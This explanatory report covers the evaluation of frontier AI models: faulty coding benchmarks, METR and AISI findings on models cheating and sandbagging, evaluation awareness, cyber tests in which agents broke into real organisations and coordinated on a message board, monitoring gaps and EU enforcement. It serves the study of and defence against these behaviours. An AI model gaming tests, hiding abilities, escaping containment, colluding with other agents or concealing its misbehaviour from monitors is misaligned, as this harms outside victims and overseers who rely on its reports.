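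| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose what to examine | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Problems examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of those examined | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken therefore applies to the whole set, and it could be too low if the filter missed faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of every task, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

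High scores on a faulty test are suspect too. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The checks on those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed correctly or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

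### One model, three time horizons

Copying a solution is one way for a model to exploit how testers score it. METR (2026) calls it "cheating" when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

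METR got three very different estimates of the model's 50% time horizon from the same runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this measures tasks by how long a person would need, not by how long the model can keep running.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
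| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%. Results on the longest tasks strongly affect that crossing point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If the tester counts some cheating as success and the 45% becomes 60%, the crossing point moves to 57 hours, far beyond any task in the test. At 65%, it moves to about 690 hours.

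Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in the test as equivalent to writing the software. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. To find out what the model could do without cheating, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

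METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers, which an independent test is supposed to replace.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had stood out for cheating in METR's tests, was in between at 12.6%, so a model's cheating rate seems to depend on the tasks and instructions as well as on the model. AISI found no clear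 link between cheating and capability. Its figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to count attempts misses some.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test poor evidence of how the model usually behaves, much as a speed camera reading is poor evidence of how fast a driver usually goes if he saw the camera and slowed down.

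In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A single run can't show that training usually has this effect. Their work also showed that awareness can change behaviour. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour reliably increased when the researchers removed the awareness. Anthropic similarly found that a model that had hardly misbehaved in tests misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with awareness.

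One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to count how often they mention that they may be in one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

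Counts of how often models mention being tested depend heavily on what the researchers include. Souly and colleagues counted any mention, even a hypothetical one, though the models often went on to treat the situation as real. *Value Leakage* (2026) also counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". A stricter definition would give lower rates for the same models.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether an interaction is a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), a team that includes AISI staff, collected 413 records of models in tests and 333 of models in real use, then showed each record to a model and asked which kind it was. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,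 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

The study also found two biases that affect comparisons between models:

- **The source of the real conversations.** Records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. In one experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none.
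- **The wording of the question.** A set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. On records from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when the question was about the motivation for the exchange, but usually did when it was about where the exchange came from.

Li and colleagues partly corrected for both biases, but their real conversations came from public sources and may differ from what a company's customers type.

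A third method is to examine a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights and found in each an internal signal that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers would. Part of the gap between the signal and the answers may come from the grader, which was told to choose the lower category when in doubt. They also report the signal from whichever layer of the network worked best, which makes it look stronger. Even so, the absence of any sign of awareness in a model's answers is clearly weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test.

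Asking a model whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it would recognise a test unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the rate they get from their method as an upper bound, provided that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Counting the model's own remarks about being tested probably gives too low a figure. Some testers have decided that the uncertainty is too great for them to reach a judgement. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

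### Why awareness does not imply sandbagging

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, look for a way to cheat, carry on as before, or deliberately underperform, which is known as **sandbagging**. In AISI's case study, models that mentioned a possible test often just did the work. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

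An ability can also be hidden for reasons other than strategy. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, so the model does badly in a test but the knowledge returns later. To establish sandbagging, a tester has to show that the model could have done better and that a bad prompt or an accident of training did not cause the shortfall.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well testers can spot models that underperform deliberately. Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team, which had to work out which models were underperforming.

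After 160 working hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average.

Training was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example from the relevant test restored both underperforming models to their full ability. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still use the score after training, but the improvement does not by itself show that a developer hid the model's abilities.

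The game does not show that any company's model sandbags, because the researchers trained these models to underperform. A model that began underperforming on its own might be easier to catch, for example if it discussed the plan in its written reasoning, or harder to catch, if it resisted retraining. The results also don't give a general detection rate, because there was only one team of investigators and both underperforming models came from the same base model.

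### Remedies

Secret questions, such as NIST's sequestered images, protect against contamination. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its first audit and called for more privately written tests. But secrecy can also hide mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, so the owner of a secret test should let a few outside experts check the answers in confidence. Secret questions also don't stop a model from searching the test environment for the answer.

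A model may recognise a test from an artificial environment, such as one with a suspiciously convenient tool, or from the task itself. To make the environment realistic, AISI closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran ordinary programming tasks in the imitation. Souly and colleagues then showed models pairs of real and simulated records. The best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the real records all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later work by Li and colleagues suggests that a difference in style could have affected some of these judgements.

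The models could still easily recognise the sabotage tasks as tests because the tasks were so sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter if a model would be just as likely to suspect a test when given the same tasks in real use. That is right in principle, but few models have done such work outside tests, so there is little real behaviour to compare the results with.

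Testers can also start from real conversations. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a conversation and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this, replacing up to nine messages. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked, so replacing the end of a conversation does not remove the original model's style.

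**Reading transcripts.** AISI's staff manually review the transcripts behind all its published capability results. As far as they know, cheating has not inflated those results, but they cannot rule out cheating that they missed. Asking the models is no substitute for this review, because when AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model's written reasoning only sometimes helps testers detect cheating. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, so written reasoning may become even less reliable for testers in future. Testers should also check what the model did, including which files it opened and which machines it contacted.

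**Examining internal representations** requires access to the model's internal signals, which outside testers seldom get for the leading commercial models. In the sandbagging game, a detector that used these signals correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but it also gave false alarms when harmless models behaved oddly.

Weakening the internal signals connected with awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, may be more useful. If a model then behaves worse, its earlier results were too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is mildly reassuring, though the researchers may have missed part of the signal. They also have to intervene gently, because one model returned empty answers when Heidari and colleagues altered its internal signals too strongly.

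Monitoring a model after release can catch problems that tests miss. Real use includes situations that testers never thought of, and a model that behaves well only in tests may misbehave there. A developer can start monitoring earlier, while only its own staff are using the model. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with finding several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

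METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because a company that catches this misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says a traditional test before release cannot establish whether such a model is behaving better or evading the monitoring, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

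## From the tested model to the system in use

METR's doubts about future models concern behaviour that changes when nobody is testing. But even a model that behaves consistently can be safer or more dangerous in use than in a test, because the conditions differ.

### What changes after a test

| What changes | The test overstates the risk if | The test understates the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer later trains the model to stay within its task | An update, or a customer's own training, adds abilities or weakens refusals |
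| Safeguards | The testers had switched the filters off | The filters were on, and attackers later get past them |
| Tools | The testers had better software than users have | Users connect the model to better software or to live data |
| Permissions | In use, the agent must ask a person before it acts | In use, the agent can spend money or delete files |
| Users | Experts ran the test, and beginners get less out of the model | An attacker has more skill or time than the testers had |
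| Defenders | The simulated target had none | Real targets have weaker protection than the simulated one |
| Scale | Few people ever attempt the task | Millions of uses make rare failures common, or many agents work together |

Several of these changes can happen at once. A company that switches on a chatbot's filters and also lets it pay invoices has reduced one risk and increased another. If the chatbot misreads one invoice in a thousand, that rate may stay the same after the change, but a mistake that had no consequences in the test can now lead to a wrong payment.

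Safeguards can differ between users of the same product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more often for users flagged as high-risk. A tester with a trusted account may therefore get answers that a flagged user would not. When a model's weights are public, users may also be able to weaken its safeguards after testing. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

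Even if nothing changes except the scale of use, a failure too rare to appear in a test may still happen many times a month in wide use, as the rule of three implies.

### What beginners achieved in a laboratory

The user matters most when a person has to carry out the model's advice. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, so they might also make beginners competent at laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an uplift trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

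For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that represent parts of the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but they had to work out the laboratory methods themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

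The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference is not significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

So few successes made it hard to detect any benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

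Other results suggest that they helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

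The models' written answers helped with some tasks more than others. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

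The trial could overstate the risk because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did the tasks separately and worked with unfiltered models. It could also understate the risk, since a real group might have more time, an experienced member or better software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also doesn't show how much a later model would help. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A model that made fewer mistakes could help beginners much more if wrong sequences were the main obstacle, but it might make little difference if the main obstacle was manual skill. The figure of 2.62 is an upper limit for mid-2025 models in this trial, so a developer could not use it to argue that a 2026 model is safe.

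The trial shows that a model's high score on a biology test is poor evidence of what a beginner can do with its help. It also tempers the British government's claim that AI helps non-experts do laboratory work they could not do before, although the two results may rest on different tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised its publication. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

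### Cyber tests that reached real companies

In the biology trial, a person had to carry out the lab work. An agent in a cyber test acts by itself, which makes the test harder to contain. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access may understate what an agent can do. But an agent with internet access may attack people who never agreed to take part. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in cyber tests had acted against outsiders.

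To isolate its test, OpenAI gave agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of attacks on software, no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

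Nobody could have learned this from the ExploitGym scores. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. A table of results would list these tasks only as failures, but what the agents did while failing was far more important than the score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym marked their work, and OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores.

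The message board also changed how agents behaved. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined after another agent told them to go ahead. Others refused to join. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this influence and the skills the agents gained by sharing discoveries.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.

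The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility, but talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in.

A score for completing the exercise would not show whether a model stops when it should. Anthropic finds it mildly encouraging that the newest model was the one that stopped, but admits that three incidents under different conditions can't establish a trend.

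AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

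AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions, which came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates of 21% and 3% are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to one long sequence.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Those choices did make the attacks possible. AISI also accepts that mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, and AISI had not expected them to deceive real people. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified which networks the agents could attack but did not explain how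 they could use the internet.

### Containing tests without spoiling them

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to:

- block internet access by default and check that the block works;
- confirm that every task has a solution;
- tell the model what it may and may not do;
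- monitor the test as it runs and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

The rules distinguish between telling a model "You should not access the internet" and telling it that it has no access. A model falsely told that it has no access can mistake a real company for part of the test. An instruction not to access the internet remains clear even if the technical block on access fails.

These rules are sensible, but they change what a test measures. Real attackers use the internet, so blocking it may hide some of an agent's ability. An explicit ban shows whether the model obeys bans, but a customer may forget to give one. Checking that tasks are solvable removes one of the main causes of the July attacks, but people also give agents impossible tasks by accident. Testers need some exercises with vague instructions and unsolvable tasks, run where the agent cannot reach real systems.

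A model can identify its testers even from inside a sealed environment. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent inside AISI's sandbox, an isolated computing environment, identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Clues to the testers' identity make evaluation awareness more likely.

### The simulated attacks of GPT-6 Astra

Another solution is to simulate the internet as well. AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 28 September 2026. It looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

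AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and set hard hacking challenges. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI also simulated the result of every tool the model used, so no attack could reach a real network. These conditions are suited to testing whether Astra would attempt such an attack if a difficult task gave it a reason to, but not to measuring how often it does so for ordinary customers.

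Most customers never give the model a task like AISI's, and those who do get a product with classifiers. The instructions and software around the model can matter just as much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

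A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. If the same hundredfold reduction applied to AISI's test, 29.2% would become about 0.3%. If one customer task in 10,000 were also as likely to prompt an attack as AISI's challenges, Astra would complete an attack in about three of every ten million tasks. At 100 million tasks a month, that would still be about 29 attacks. Both assumptions are guesses, and others would give very different results, so estimating the rate in ordinary use from AISI's rate requires data on how people use the product.

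To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and be good enough to succeed. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so part of the gap in completed attacks may come from skill. The simulation may also have affected the results, because a simulated maintainer might accept bad code that a real one would reject.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. In one, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran the models on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's programming work, and Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. All these results could be correct, because Astra may respect a clearly stated limit better than Sol and still be more likely to complete an attack when the limits are vague and the task is hard.

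The 54,000 tasks are more relevant to a software company that wants help with routine programming, because they are closer to its work, though OpenAI ran that test itself. AISI's result is more worrying for a security firm that plans to give Astra hard hacking tasks with fewer filters. Socket criticised OpenAI for omitting the unfavourable outside findings from its launch announcement, although the longer technical document published with the model included some of them.

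### Internal use and later updates

Apollo Research's objection that tests before release come too late applies even more strongly to a model that its developer never plans to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An institute that tested only products awaiting release would never have seen it. OpenAI now requires an alignment check before its own staff can use a model.

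Updates create the opposite problem, because they can make a test out of date soon after the launch. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. OpenAI tests new models with jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. Similarly, a hospital could keep a few hundred questions about doses and ask them again whenever its supplier changes the chatbot. This would catch many old faults that return, but not new ones that the questions don't cover. The hospital would also need the supplier to tell it about every change.

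Incidents can supply new tests. Anthropic built simulations based partly on the attacks in the OpenAI and AISI tests, and ran several of its public models through them. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. That model attacked simulated companies and tried to get around monitoring, while none of the public models misbehaved to the same degree. The trained model's behaviour shows that the simulations can detect this kind of misbehaviour, which makes the public models' better results more believable. The simulations may still miss a model that misbehaves for other reasons.

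### Reports of incidents

A published incident can lead other organisations to look for similar problems. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and found break-ins dating back to April. By 30 July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. On 4 August, the day AISI disclosed its incident, another outside tester reported similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

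The number of reports is a poor measure of how often incidents happen. Some go unnoticed, and a company that searches thoroughly will report more than one that doesn't look. Reports also rarely state how many uses went well. The developer usually knows most about the cause, so outsiders may have to rely on its account unless someone else can examine the records.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their report is much firmer evidence than a press summary. Public databases are useful mainly for finding cases. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a summary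 written by AI. Readers can use it to find the Anthropic case, but it adds no independent evidence. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, which may make the record of incidents depend less on their goodwill.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch problems while they are happening, but only where someone has switched it on. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, but not of the agents in the July tests. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and improving its monitoring. Anthropic had a similar gap, because it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had finished.

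Somebody also has to act on the warning. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

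False alarms make such rules hard to follow. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. Staff who found nothing wrong in the first hundred might well dismiss the next one. A second check can reduce false alarms, but it may also discard some real ones.

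Monitoring depends on who runs the model. A developer can watch activity on its own servers, within the limits of its privacy promises to customers, and close an account or change a filter. It can't do this when someone runs a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3, on a private computer. Outsiders can repeat the tests on Kimi K3 and collect reports of misuse, but Moonshot can't see what most private users do with it.

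## How laws, agreements and developers act on test results

A test or monitor can reveal a problem, but nothing changes until somebody acts on the result. Suppose a food inspector finds a restaurant keeping chicken at 12°C, above the legal limit of 8°C. The inspector has the power to close the kitchen and does so, and an owner who reopens it without permission pays a fine. This process needs five things: a result, a threshold, someone with authority, a decision, and a consequence for ignoring the decision. The owner could argue that 12°C is cool enough if there were no legal limit, and could reopen without penalty if there were no fine.

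Most arrangements for AI models lack at least one of these links.

| Arrangement | Result | Threshold | Who decides | Consequence for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer's tests, or the European Commission's own evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | The Commission | A fine |
| Laws in New York, California and Illinois | The developer's own tests and incident reports; in Illinois also an audit | Mostly what the developer's published framework says | The developer decides on release | Penalties for breaking the law; in New York, up to $3 million |
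| White House Accord | The company's controls and an outside auditor's assessment | None so far | The company and a committee of its board | None |
| June 2026 order | Classified cyber benchmarks | Classified | The NSA decides whether the order covers a model; the developer decides on release | None in the order |
| AISI and CAISSI | The institute's tests | None with legal force | The developer | None |
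| A developer's own policy | Its own and invited tests | Set by the developer | Its executives | None, unless a law enforces the policy |

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has every link, at least on paper. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office. It can escalate in five steps:

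1. **Talk to the developer.** The European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. **Request information.** The European Commission's *Article 91*, its online text of that part of the law, covers documents and other information about compliance.
3. **Evaluate the model.** According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel.
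4. **Request measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Impose a fine.** The ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

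The third step gives the Commission a legal right to examine a model, which AISI and CAISSI lack. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. This access may include everything the developer's own employees can see, which is more than OpenAI has given the evaluators it invited.

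The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This partly solves the problem NIST and Scale AI face in keeping their questions secret. But it depends on the developer's honesty, because the Commission may find it hard to check from outside whether the logging is off.

The regulation's rules on independence may be harder to apply, because many of the best-qualified testers have recently worked for developers. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with AI developers, and any contracts between them during at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer under examination can object to the appointment.

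The threshold, "serious and substantiated concern", is vague. Because it sets no score, developers can't train a model to land just below it. But they don't know in advance which result will lead to action, and two officials could read the same result differently.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings to fine the developer. To do this, it must show an urgent risk of serious damage and have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming test result may therefore not be enough for an emergency ban if the developer seems to have followed the rules.

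### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed only the first two steps. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because he represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

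Some of these requests asked about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of enforcement, because without it the office can't assess whether developers are meeting their obligations.

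Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. Companies have to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

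According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters to testers who rely on a model's written reasoning.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, incidents have prompted the Commission's questions, and there is no public sign that test scores have led to any.

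Any case may depend on whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act has exemptions for research, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will not cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

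The law is also less clear about outside testers than Virkkunen suggested. She told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts to test them. Schwab and colleagues read the Act as requiring adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they say its technical rules do not require a third party to do it. The EU's Code of Practice is much more detailed than the Act, but it binds only the companies that have signed it.

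For now, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, says that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use every measure available, up to fines and removal from the market, and to make sure the EU can verify developers' claims about test results. Verification may matter more, because the Commission will struggle to defend a decision based on a result it can't check.

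### What twenty jurisdictions require

Few other governments could act on a bad result. In their August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The survey's abstract names only the EU as having such a duty, but the text of the findings is more specific, so it seems safer to count South Korea as well. However, South Korea's law covers a broad class of AI businesses and does not single out developers.

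Even where rules call for a test, the organisation being assessed usually runs it. Of the 136 provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow or require an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions offer a choice.

The survey also counted how often the rules name each type of test. Safety testing is named most often, in 21 provisions. Uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in AISI's 2024 account of its methods. Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system, appears four times, three of them in a New South Wales framework for government agencies and one in India's AI guidelines.

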